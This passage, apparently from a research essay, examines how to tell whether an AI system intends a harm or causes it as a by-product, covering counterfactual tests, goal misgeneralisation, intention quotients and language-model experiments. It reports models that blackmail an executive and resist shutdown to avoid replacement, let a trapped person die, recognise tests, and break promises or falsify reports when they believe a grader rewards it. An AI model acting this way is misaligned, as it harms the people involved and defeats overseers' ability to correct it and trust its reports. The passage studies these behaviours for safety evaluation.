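Kamm's party gives a different result. Suppose the hosts value the fun at 5, the effort of giving the party at −1, and cleaning up alone at a further −6. With their friends' help, the party is worth 4. Without it, the party is worth −2 and they call it off, so the removal version implies that they give the party to get help with the cleaning. The guarantee version avoids this mistake. If the hosts knew that their friends would feel indebted to them anyway, they would still have to give a party to have any fun. If they could have the fun without a party, there would be no mess to clear up, so the fun passes the test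 by itself and the friends' help belongs to no minimal set.

This difference between the party and the bombing depends on treating the mess as an effect of giving a party. If the mess came from the fun, guaranteeing the fun would also guarantee the mess, and a minimal set would include both the fun and the help. The rebuilding case is harder to redescribe this way, since nobody can rebuild a facility that is still standing.

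Kamm need not accept the calculation, because its definition treats everything an agent needs from an action as something the agent acts to bring about, and she denies this. The calculation does show that nothing in the planners' beliefs and values, as we have described them so far, can explain her exception.

### Why a cost on deaths is not enough

Kamm's planners would not kill any survivors of the raid, even if doing so were easy and safe. One might think this is because they regard deaths as bad, and that we left this out of their utility function.

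Suppose they count the deaths as a loss of 4. Bombing is now worth 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 to them, so they still bomb. They then find that the facility is in ruins but the civilians are alive. If they do nothing, the community will rebuild, and the bombers will be left with −1 from the bombing. If they kill the survivors, at a further loss of 1, they end up with 10 − 4 − 1 − 1 = 4, so they do better by killing them.

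A larger loss would not change this. Let the loss from the deaths be any number, k:

1. The bombing was worthwhile only if 10 − k was greater than the cost of bombing.
2. Once the facility is destroyed, the cost of bombing is spent whatever the planners do next. Killing the survivors gains them 10 − k, minus the cost of the further step.
3. If the further step costs no more than the bombing did, then 10 − k is greater than its cost too, so they take it.

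Any loss large enough to stop them from killing the survivors would also have stopped them from bombing. The argument holds for any value of lasting success, not only 10. It assumes that the further step is at least as likely to work as the bombing was, and that the planners have no better option, such as a harmless way to prevent rebuilding. Kamm's step is very easy, so it would normally involve a much smaller loss than an air raid.

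An agent that values only outcomes is therefore never like Kamm's planners, however much it dislikes people dying. If it was willing to bomb because the deaths would be useful, it is also willing to kill for the same benefit if doing so involves no greater loss. To refuse, it must care about how the deaths come about. It might have a rule against killing people as a separate act, or count such a killing as much worse than a death caused by bombing a military target. In the example with a loss of 4, if the step itself involves a loss of 1, the agent would have to count the further killing as worse by at least 5.

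Many people do have such rules, so Kamm's planners are psychologically realistic. An AI system might have one too, if its developers trained or programmed it to follow certain prohibitions. But we cannot assume that a system has such a rule just because it gives some weight to human lives.

Adding the rule against killing survivors to the model still does not make the deaths unintended under the 2018 definition. Neither bombing nor holding back would break the rule, so it changes neither option's utility. With a loss of 4 for the deaths, bombing is worth 5, and holding back is worth 6 if both the destruction and the deaths are guaranteed. These two effects still form a minimal set. The deaths therefore count as intended whether or not the planners would be willing to kill survivors.

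Dropping the assumption that agents maximise utility does not help either. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) describes an agent by a rule that makes its action depend on certain effects, without requiring the rule to be rational. Its example is a smoker who would stop if smoking gave no pleasure, but would carry on if it left no tar in the lungs. The smoker therefore intends the pleasure but not the tar. Kamm's planners would call off the raid if it caused no deaths, so by this standard they intend the deaths.

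To represent Kamm's distinction, a model would have to include the planners' second decision as well as their first. Both groups' policies would be to bomb, but only one group's would include killing any survivors. The 2015 definition can handle plans with several decisions, but by design it excludes backup plans and covers only the best outcome the agent foresees. Both groups foresee that the civilians will die in the raid, so the calculation leaves out what they would do about survivors.

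## Inferring intention when the goal is unknown

To compute an intention from a causal model, we need to know what the agent believes and how much it values each outcome. Nobody has this information for a system that acquired its goals through training. Ward and colleagues give two definitions of intention. The first uses beliefs and values, and corrects a mistake in the 2018 definition. The second needs only the agent's behaviour, and they prove that the two definitions agree under certain conditions.

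### Intending an outcome in some circumstances but not others

Ward and colleagues' main example is an algorithm that recommends content and gets utility when the user watches. Some users want comedy and others want drama, but all of them will watch addictive content. The algorithm can get the same utility by matching each user's taste or by showing everyone addictive content. Suppose it does the second. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, and the algorithm gets the watch time regardless of what it recommended.

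The algorithm seems to intend that users who are awake watch, but not that the app play to a sleeping user. Ward and colleagues get this result by keeping the procedure of the 2018 definition but guaranteeing each effect only in some of the circumstances the agent thinks possible. Suppose that, with certain effects guaranteed in certain circumstances, some reference policy the agent could have followed instead would be at least as good for it as its actual policy was. If no smaller set of effects or circumstances would have been enough, the agent intentionally causes those effects in those circumstances.

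Suppose utility is the number of hours watched. Users are awake 80% of the time and watch for one hour if the content suits them. They are asleep the other 20% of the time, and the app plays for eight hours. Addictive content then gives the algorithm an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4. Content that nobody wants to watch gives it 1.6, all from sleeping users. If we guarantee the hour of watching when users are awake, the unwanted content also gives 2.4, so the algorithm intends that hour. Guaranteeing the eight hours when users are asleep adds nothing, because the app would play for those hours anyway.

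The 2018 rule treats the best possible result as the intended one. Under this rule, the algorithm would intend the eight hours of playing to a sleeping user, even though it cannot influence them, and not the hour of watching that explains its choice.

The new definition also handles the case the old rule was meant for. Suppose an operation saves one patient in ten, and every patient dies without it. If we guarantee survival in the one case where the operation would succeed, the surgeon does just as well by not operating. Guaranteeing death in the other nine doesn't change the surgeon's reason to operate. The surgeon therefore intends to save the patient, even when the patient dies.

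An investigator who uses this definition should also consider circumstances that did not arise. Suppose that on one day in ten a landslide kills everyone in the valley below the chemical plant, and the means system cannot tell which day it will be. If it opens the valve on the day of the landslide, it does not intentionally cause the deaths, because they would have happened anyway. But it is following the same policy as on every other day, and it follows that policy in order to kill. Similarly, when someone shoots at a distant victim and misses, we can find the intention to kill only by considering the circumstances in which the shot would have hit.

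Ward and colleagues' revised definition keeps the minimal sets and reference policies of the 2018 definition, so it can still miss a weaker reason. The 2018 definition missed the deaths as a reason when the bomber valued the factory's destruction more.

### What a path in the diagram allows

Two results limit what an agent can intend under this definition. First, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if, according to its own causal model, its decision causes that outcome. An agent that believes the outcome will be the same whatever it does therefore cannot intend to cause it. This limit depends on the agent's beliefs, even if they are wrong.

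The second result is that an intended outcome must lie on a path of arrows in the influence diagram from the decision to something the agent values. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Arrows run from the fire to the insurance payment and from the payment to Bob's utility. An arrow also runs from the fire to the car, but none runs from the car to his utility, so he cannot have intended to destroy it.

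Conversely, if a diagram contains such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities would make the agent intend an outcome on it. The actual equations may be different, so the path shows only that the intention is possible.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, had already found the same condition for what they call an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable if it can influence its utility through that variable. Their example is another recommender, which chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks. The designers want the system to suit the user's interests but not to polarise the user into clicking more predictably. To test for an incentive to control opinions, we keep the post the same but give the user the opinions that a different post would have produced. If the expected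 clicks change, the incentive exists.

A system can have an incentive to control something without intending to bring it about. To show this, we add a reluctant by-product system to the chemical plant example. It has the same values as the original by-product system, except that it also counts the deaths as a loss of 4. The table compares each system's utility when it opens the valve with the utility it would get if it opened the valve but the people fared as they would have with the valve shut.

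| System | Opens the valve | Opens the valve, but nobody dies | Incentive to control deaths? | Deaths intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 9 | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| By-product, indifferent to deaths | 9 | 9 | No | No |
| By-product, reluctant | 5 | 9 | Yes | No |

The reluctant system has an incentive to control the deaths because it would do better if it could prevent them. Its diagram contains a path from the decision through the deaths to its utility, while the indifferent system's diagram does not. Any system that cares about people will have a path from human deaths to its utility, so such a path is not in itself a bad sign.

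The direction of the change in utility is more informative. If nobody dies, the means system loses utility and the reluctant system gains it. But even a loss does not prove intention, because a system that treated the deaths as a minor side benefit would also lose a little.

The absence of a path is more useful to a designer than its presence. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a forerunner of Everitt and colleagues' paper, notes that an agent can never gain utility by intervening on a variable that has no path to its utility. A designer can check this before training and without any numbers. However, the check is unreliable if the diagram is inaccurate. If the designer leaves out the people who might shut down a chemical plant, the diagram will show no path through their deaths, but a system with information about them may still find one.

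### Watching for a change of policy

Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, explains why we cannot work out what an agent values just by watching what it does. All the effects of an action occur together, whether or not the agent intended them. Playing sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which helps them live longer, and it may also win them medals. We could know all of this and still not know why a particular person plays.

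Compagno's solution is to block one effect and see whether the action continues. For example, we could bar a random half of a group of athletes from competitions. If the barred athletes kept training as often as the others, that would be evidence that they were not training to win medals. This is the removal version of the counterfactual test, carried out as an experiment.

Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition uses the guarantee version. They represent a system by the policy it would adopt under each possible change to its environment, and leave out its utility. We guarantee an outcome in certain circumstances and see whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would have led to a change, the system intended to cause that outcome.

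If a landslide were about to kill everyone below the chemical plant anyway, only the by-product system would still open the valve. An investigator could therefore tell it from the other two without knowing what any of them valued.

The behavioural definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and values if two conditions hold:

- Whatever we change in the environment, the system chooses the policy that gives it the most utility.
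- It departs from the reference policy only when it gets strictly more by doing so.

The first condition ensures that the system changes policy for the right reason. Fixing an effect at the value it would have had under the system's actual policy doesn't change how much that policy is worth. An optimal system will therefore abandon it only if another policy has become at least as good, as the definition based on beliefs and values requires.

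Without this condition, the behavioural definition can attribute an intention that is absent or miss one that is present. Suppose a crude controller closes the valve whenever an alarm sounds. If the landslide sets off an alarm, the controller closes the valve, and we would conclude that it had been trying to kill people. Another controller might have learned to open the valve because killing people had kept production going in the past. If it kept opening the valve out of habit after everyone was dead, we would conclude that their deaths had never mattered to its choice.

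The second condition deals with ties. Suppose the means system loses nothing by opening the valve. If the deaths are going to happen anyway, it gets 10 whether or not it opens the valve. Under the definition based on beliefs and values, the deaths are intended, because leaving the valve shut has become just as good. But the system might still open the valve, and we would see no change in its behavior. The second condition rules this out by requiring the system to leave the valve shut when it gains nothing by opening it.

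The system must also know about the change. A landslide will not affect the choice of a system that does not expect it. Ward and colleagues assume that the observers and the system share a causal model, so the system also believes that whatever the observers think they have guaranteed is guaranteed.

Compagno's method offers a way to separate ends from means, which observing a change of policy cannot do. Suppose we think people play sport to get fit, but their real end might be an earlier step in the chain, such as losing weight. We cannot test this by preventing weight loss, because that would prevent fitness too. Compagno instead imagines a diet without protein, which lets people lose weight but not get fit, and asks whether they would keep playing. At the chemical plant, we could arrange for the works to shut down whether or not the gas is released, while still letting the gas kill people.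 The system that kills as a means to a shutdown would then have no reason to open the valve, but the system that kills as an end would still open it.

### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues had already run an experiment of this kind on video-game agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained the agents on CoinRun, where a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agents only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

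Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) got the same result in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They also trained an agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and this agent went for the coin wherever it was placed. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made a large difference.

Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural definition to both kinds of agent. The first agent carried on to the end of the level even when the coin was right in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. The second agent stopped travelling to the end once it could get the coin nearby, so it had intended to get it. Ward and colleagues did not check every set of outcomes, which they say is infeasible in practice, so they conclude only that getting the coin was not, by itself, a sufficient reason for the first agent's policy.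 Moving the coin closer also does not quite guarantee that the agent gets it, because the agent still has to touch it.

An agent can bring about an outcome more than half the time without aiming at it, because the outcome lies in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent, trained with the coin always on the right, still got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin could be elsewhere. A baseline that moved to the right at random, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. An observer who had only counted coins would have been misled about the agent's goal.

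The experiments also show how hard it is to say what an agent *was* aiming at. The first agent might have been heading right or heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to decide in favour of heading right. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of the 102 trials they counted. During training, "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" described the same behaviour, so an observer could not have told from the agent's actions which description was better.

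A third game concerns means and ends. Agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then made keys twice as common as chests. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. Keys had been a means to the reward the designers chose, but the agents pursued them as one would pursue an end.

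The 2025 paper *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes the same ambiguity in people's choices. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, either because she prefers the taste or because she wants to be healthy. The usual methods by which AI systems learn people's goals fail to distinguish these explanations. A single killing by an AI system would be just as ambiguous. To learn whether killing was an end or a means, we would need to see what the system did when killing no longer served its other goals.

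These game-playing agents may not intend anything. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies Duff's conditions to agents that learn by trial and error without building a model of their world. Their reward could stand in for a desire, and training makes them more likely to repeat actions that led to it. But Duff also requires a belief that the action might bring about the result, and the paper concedes that attributing such a belief to these agents may stretch the notion too far. An agent without a model cannot work out that an outcome is now guaranteed. It can only respond as its training has shaped it to, so it is unlikely to meet Ward and colleagues' first condition in situations unlike those it trained on.

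### The GPT-4 demonstrations

Ward and colleagues also tried their behavioural definition on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and that newer models have long since surpassed. They gave it a prompt, changed the prompt so that some outcome had already happened or was certain to happen, and checked whether the meaning of its answer changed.

In the first demonstration, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user said an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

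In the second experiment, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user had already said "banana", GPT-4 agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the user had said "apple", it kept hinting at a banana, which shows that naming just any fruit was not enough to stop the hints.

They then added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and told GPT-4 to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it first had to get the user to say "monkey", and moved on to "banana" once the user had done so. This is consistent with "monkey" being a means to "banana". A further check would be to have the user say "banana" first. If GPT-4 still steered the conversation towards monkeys, it would be treating "monkey" as an end.

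In the last demonstration, which went wrong, a user asked GPT-4 to translate into English a French text with instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive. GPT-4 translated it. Ward and colleagues then added a sentence in which the user claimed to know already how to make C-4, and GPT-4 refused. Guaranteeing the outcome that the user knew how to make C-4 had changed the policy. Under the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had therefore translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

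Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GPT-4 had not connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, just as Louis had not connected the pedestrian with his uncle. If so, the added sentence changed what the model knew, and GPT-4 did not intentionally teach anyone to make explosives with its original translation. The second is that GPT-4 knew all along what the text was about, but the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they say, teaching the user may have been intentional.

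The second explanation does not support that conclusion. If the new sentence changed how GPT-4 weighed its goals, the experiment did not hold GPT-4's values constant, and the refusal is not evidence of why it translated the text the first time. It may have been trying only to provide a translation, with the user's new knowledge as a foreseen by-product. A better experiment would include a third prompt that named C-4 without saying that the user knew how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, we could attribute the refusal to the word "C-4" rather than to the guaranteed outcome.

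The heart attack demonstration has the same weakness, though its result is more believable. News of an ambulance guarantees medical help, but it may also make the situation seem more serious or the user more responsible. Any sentence we add to a prompt to guarantee an outcome also conveys other information.

Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 approximately met the condition of optimal behaviour, because it adapted to its prompts and did many kinds of task well. But a model can do many tasks well without pursuing the same goals in all of them. Ward and colleagues also concede that it is unclear how far a language model behaves like an optimal agent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals, whose drives we can usually guess. A dog wants food, so we can infer from its behaviour where it thinks the food is. We are often unsure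 of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

The "banana" goal also came from the prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) notes that when researchers supply a goal, the resulting behaviour does not show that the model has any goal of its own. The source of the goal matters less for telling means from by-products. If an operator told a system to maximise production and it killed people because they were about to stop production, their deaths would still be a means. But to find out whether a system would ever kill people as an end of its own, we would have to observe it when nobody had given it that end.

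### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, take a different approach. They start with a harm that has already happened and ask how close the agent came to making it as likely as possible. At each moment they compute three probabilities of the harm: the highest that any policy could achieve, the lowest that any policy could achieve, and the one that results from the agent's own policy. They then define two measures:

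- The *scope of agency* is the highest probability minus the lowest. It measures how much the agent could affect whether the harm happened.
- The *intention quotient* is the agent's probability minus the lowest, divided by the scope of agency. It is 1 if the agent made the harm as likely as it could, and 0 if it made the harm as unlikely as it could.

For example, suppose a driver could make a collision 90% likely by trying to cause it and 10% likely by trying to avoid it, and actually makes it 70% likely. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. For a whole sequence of events, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more influence.

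They tried this on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian at a crossing, where a parked truck blocked the view and the road was slippery. They counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and a quotient of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, either way only if the scope of agency was at least 0.5. They also left out policies that stopped the car when no pedestrian was near, to avoid comparing the car with unreasonably slow drivers.

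In the original collision, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope of agency was only 0.18. The car had come close to making the collision as likely as possible, but it could hardly have changed the outcome on that road. The researchers therefore generated similar scenarios, varying how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there.

| Scenarios, including the original | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
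|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

After 21 scenarios both figures had reached the thresholds, and the method found evidence that the car had hit the pedestrian intentionally. Cano Córdoba and colleagues then compared this driver with two others. In that comparison the first driver had a quotient of 0.86, the second 0.53 and the third 0.14. The second driver's case was still undecided after 100 scenarios.

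Cano Córdoba's later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, explains that he and his colleagues designed the first driver to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, the second to ignore the pedestrian, and the third to be cautious. The scores match these designs, which is encouraging. But none of the three drivers would reliably hit the pedestrian as a by-product of pursuing another goal.

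### Reliable by-products score just as high

At the chemical plant, the intention quotient is the same for all three original systems. Each could make the deaths certain by opening the valve or prevent them by leaving it shut, and each opens it. All three therefore have a scope of agency of 1 and an intention quotient of 1, although the by-product system is not trying to kill anyone.

More scenarios would not help if they varied only things like the wind or the width of the valve. The counterfactual test requires scenarios in which the deaths can no longer depend on the system's choice. We might give everyone a gas mask, so that nobody can die, or suppose that a landslide will kill them all anyway. But in both scenarios the highest and lowest probabilities of death are equal, so the scope of agency is 0 and the quotient is 0 divided by 0. Cano Córdoba and colleagues weight each moment by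 its scope of agency, so they give no weight to the scenarios that would separate the by-product system from the other two.

We can get around this by adding an option instead of removing the harm. Suppose the plant has a second valve that speeds up production just as much, releases no gas and costs slightly less to open. The deaths still depend on the system's choice, so the scope of agency is still 1. The by-product system opens the second valve and scores 0. The means system opens the deadly valve and scores 1, because the people in the valley would still shut down the works if it opened the second one. The end system also opens the deadly valve and scores 1. Adding the second valve lets us use the quotient to answer Kamm's question about switching targets. A high quotient is good evidence of intention only if the agent could have achieved its other goals equally well without the harm.

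The thesis acknowledges part of the problem with an example of a car that misreads 30 on speed signs as 80. The car speeds up to 80 km/h wherever the limit is 30, so the quotient suggests that it is speeding on purpose there, but it is trying to drive at the limit. The thesis argues that the measure is still useful because a car with this fault is as dangerous to other road users as one that speeds deliberately. This is a good reason to hold the manufacturer accountable, but it does not help us find out what the car was aiming at.

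Cano Córdoba also argues that intentional and reckless drivers behave differently in other scenarios. A driver who wants to hit the pedestrian will wait until the pedestrian is vulnerable, while a reckless one pays no attention. This difference explains why the reckless driver scored only 0.53, since ignoring the pedestrian led to a collision only some of the time. But a system whose best route to its goal always causes the harm has no need to wait for an opportunity, and will score as high as one that is trying to cause it.

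A low score can mislead too. The thesis lists three reasons why an agent that intends a result may not pursue it optimally: its training may have ended too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have learned in a slightly different environment. Duff's killer, who shoots from 200 yards to avoid getting caught, would score lower than one who walked up to the victim. A score of 0.5 could therefore come from an agent that intends the death or from one that is merely careless.

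The method also requires a full model of the environment and a known policy, which investigators would rarely have for a real system. It leaves out what the agent believes, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to find only evidence of intentional behaviour, not intention itself.

### Commitment, design and overall scores

The thesis adds a measure of commitment, which is closer to Bratman's account of the role of intentions in plans. An agent is committed to a result if, from some point on, the result's quotient stays high while the result is still possible and not yet almost certain. The agent may give up once success becomes too unlikely, or turn to something else once success is assured. This measure would help distinguish a driver who keeps manoeuvring towards a pedestrian from one who makes a single bad turn. It would not exclude a by-product that every step of a plan makes more likely,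 since the quotient would stay high throughout.

Other recent work measures something close to intention, but not the intention behind a particular harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI system expects from a decision by using the system's internal model to compare that decision with a baseline decision that would have avoided the harm. By this measure, all three systems expect the same harm from opening the valve.

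Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose rating an AI system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence. The average gives an overall level of intentionality, which regulators could use to decide how much supervision the system needs. They have not yet validated the test. Even if it works, it will measure how far a system behaves like an agent with intentions, not which results the system intends, so the means system and the by-product system could get the same score on all five qualities.

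*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to a system's design. An outcome counts as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This can give a different answer from a test of the system itself. If the engineers who built the means system wanted only a productive chemical plant, the deaths are unintentional by this standard, even though the system opens the valve in order to kill.

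## Experiments on language models

Researchers can test what a language model is aiming at by putting it in a simulated situation, changing what a harmful act would achieve there, and seeing whether the model still commits the act. Ward and colleagues did this in short conversations with GPT-4. Researchers have since tested models that can send emails, edit files and run programs, and have repeated each situation many times.

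### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts, the models worked in a simulated company's email system. In one scenario, several models facing shutdown, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he stopped the shutdown. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) gives blackmail rates of 79% to 96%, though this range probably covers only the models that blackmailed most often.

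According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), models in the study acted against the company's interests when they faced either replacement or a conflict between their assigned goal and what the company now wanted.

Taking away the threat of replacement applies the guarantee version of the counterfactual test, because the model will then keep running whatever it does. If it stops blackmailing, that is evidence that it was blackmailing in order to keep running. We also have to take away the conflict of goals, or the model might still blackmail the executive to protect its goal. We could apply the removal version by leaving the threat in place and making the blackmail useless, for example by having the shutdown order come from a committee that the executive cannot influence.

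*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* summarises a follow-up study by Gomez that included situations with neither pressure. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, still used sensitive information to coerce people. Since nobody had threatened to replace them, they cannot have done so to avoid replacement. They may have valued the coercion for its own sake, or they may have learned to respond to compromising information this way without any further aim.

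The original researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, so their experiment could not test whether the models would have preferred one. Gomez also gave ten models a harmless alternative, an externally controlled channel for raising concerns, and the blackmail rate fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. This drop suggests that coercion was mostly a means, since a model that wanted to hurt the executive for its own sake would have had little use for the channel. But the models may also have inferred from the description of the channel what they were supposed to do.

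Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, varied what it told models about the consequences of a shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* describes how models worked through maths problems after a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They resisted more when they were told that they would never run again. If they had resisted only to finish the problems, this information should have made no difference. But "you will never run again" is dramatic and may have prompted the models to act like an AI in a story.

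### What else a change of wording can do

A new sentence in a prompt can change a model's behaviour in ways that have nothing to do with what the harm would achieve. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* illustrates four of them:

- **The model may read the sentence as an instruction.** A user told Google's Gemma 3 that a correct answer would help him build a weapon and a wrong one would not, and asked for a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter, which looks like deception, but then announced that it was trying to disrupt his plan. It had probably taken the request as a rule about how to refuse.
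- **The sentence may reveal a test.** Most of the models that the researchers questioned thought prompts from a well-known honesty benchmark were much less likely to occur in real use than prompts from actual customers. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them.
- **The sentence may change what the model believes.** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept saying so under questioning. The researchers think it may really have come to believe this, in which case it was not lying.
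- **The model may start to play a part.** Gemini 2.5 Pro, cast as a secret service agent covering up a security breach, lied to the President. It also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would.

Role-play is a serious rival explanation for the blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude took the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AI systems behave in stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a model on both documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

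If this explanation is right, a model might stop blackmailing once the threat to it is removed simply because the story no longer calls for blackmail. The blackmail could still be a means, since the character blackmails to survive. A model that played this character with access to real email accounts would do real harm for the character's reasons. But the goal would belong to the character, so we could not expect the same model to have it if given a different name or a less dramatic prompt.

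### From a yes-or-no answer to a difference in rates

Under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, we look for a change of policy. But a language model's policy assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and almost any change to the prompt alters them slightly. Investigators therefore have to run each version of the prompt many times and measure how much the rate of the harmful act changes.

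Suppose we put a language model in the means system's place at a simulated chemical plant. In 100 runs, the model opens the valve 60 times. We then do 100 more runs in which everyone in the valley has a gas mask and the model knows it, and it opens the valve 15 times.

The rate fell by 45 percentage points. With 100 runs of each version, the true difference probably lies between 33 and 57 points. This is good evidence that the deaths, or something that depends on them, often affected the model's choice.

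The rates are less informative about any single run. If the masks never make the model more likely to open the valve, then 45 of the 60 openings, or 75%, depended on the deaths, but we cannot tell which 45. If the masks stop the model in some runs and prompt it to open the valve in others, the share that depended on the deaths could be anywhere from 75% to 100%.

To check whether the wording caused the fall, we can add a third version in which everyone has a gas mask, but the masks don't work against this gas and the model is told that the people will die. If it still opens the valve about 57 times in 100, mentioning masks makes little difference, so the fall to 15 must be due to the people surviving. If it opens the valve only 20 times, mentioning masks explains most of the fall, and we have learned little about what the model was aiming at.

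Small samples can miss a harmful tendency. If a model commits no harmful acts in 20 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval still includes true rates of up to about 16%.

### The trapped executive

*I must delete the evidence* describes a scenario from *Agentic Misalignment* in which an executive was locked in a room where the oxygen was running out, and the model could report the emergency or let him die. Models often failed to report it. Anthropic's researchers called the scenario highly improbable.

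To show that the death was a means, we would have to compare this scenario with one in which the death would not help the model. In the second scenario, the same man is trapped in the same room, but his colleagues have already decided to replace the model and will do so whether he lives or dies. If the models then reported the emergency much more often, the death in the first scenario was probably a means of avoiding replacement. If they still let him die just as often, we would need another explanation.

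The models might want the man's death as an end, or they might be following a rule against raising alarms, which would make his death a by-product. They might also be bad at handling emergencies. To find out, we could change the scenario so that the trapped employee has nothing to do with the model's future, and measure how often the models call for help.

*I must delete the evidence* describes no comparison of this kind, so its result shows that models let a simulated person die, but not whether they did so to bring about his death.

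### Changing what a grader rewards

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, even if its developers want something else. Such a model will behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, so to discover what it is aiming at, we have to test it in cases where the grader rewards something else.

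Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing models' beliefs. Their subjects were partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that included no safety training. The experiment on honesty had four steps:

1. Make two copies of the same version of o3.
2. Train one copy on invented documents which say that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Train the other on documents in which these preferences are the other way round.
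3. Give both copies a programming task in which they must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. They can finish the task only by breaking the promise.
4. Compare how often they break it.

The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs each.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
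| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader wanted honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

A difference in percentage points can mislead when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, because the rate has little room to move. Højmark and colleagues therefore compared log-odds in their experiments on neutral matters of programming style. The log-odds of a rate *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Applying the same measure to the broken promises gives a difference of about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one.

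### Why they trained the beliefs in

Højmark and colleagues had two reasons not to state the grader's preference in the prompt, though that would have been easier. The invented preferences were often implausible, so a model might not believe them. A model might also recognise the test and do what it thought the testers wanted. This happened when they tried prompts. One model called the grader's stated preference a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead.

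Training a model to hold one belief can also change its other beliefs. At first, the researchers changed what models believed about only one authority at a time. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned from invented documents that EU law preferred a certain programming style, it concluded that the leadership must want to follow EU law, and adopted the style. Its behaviour changed because the documents had changed its belief about the leadership, not because it cared about EU law. The researchers ruled out this explanation by teaching models that the two authorities had opposite preferences.

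The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership, respectively. It correctly identified the grader and leadership models in all four sets of programming tasks. In three of the four sets, however, the model trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to that model's training rather than to their method.

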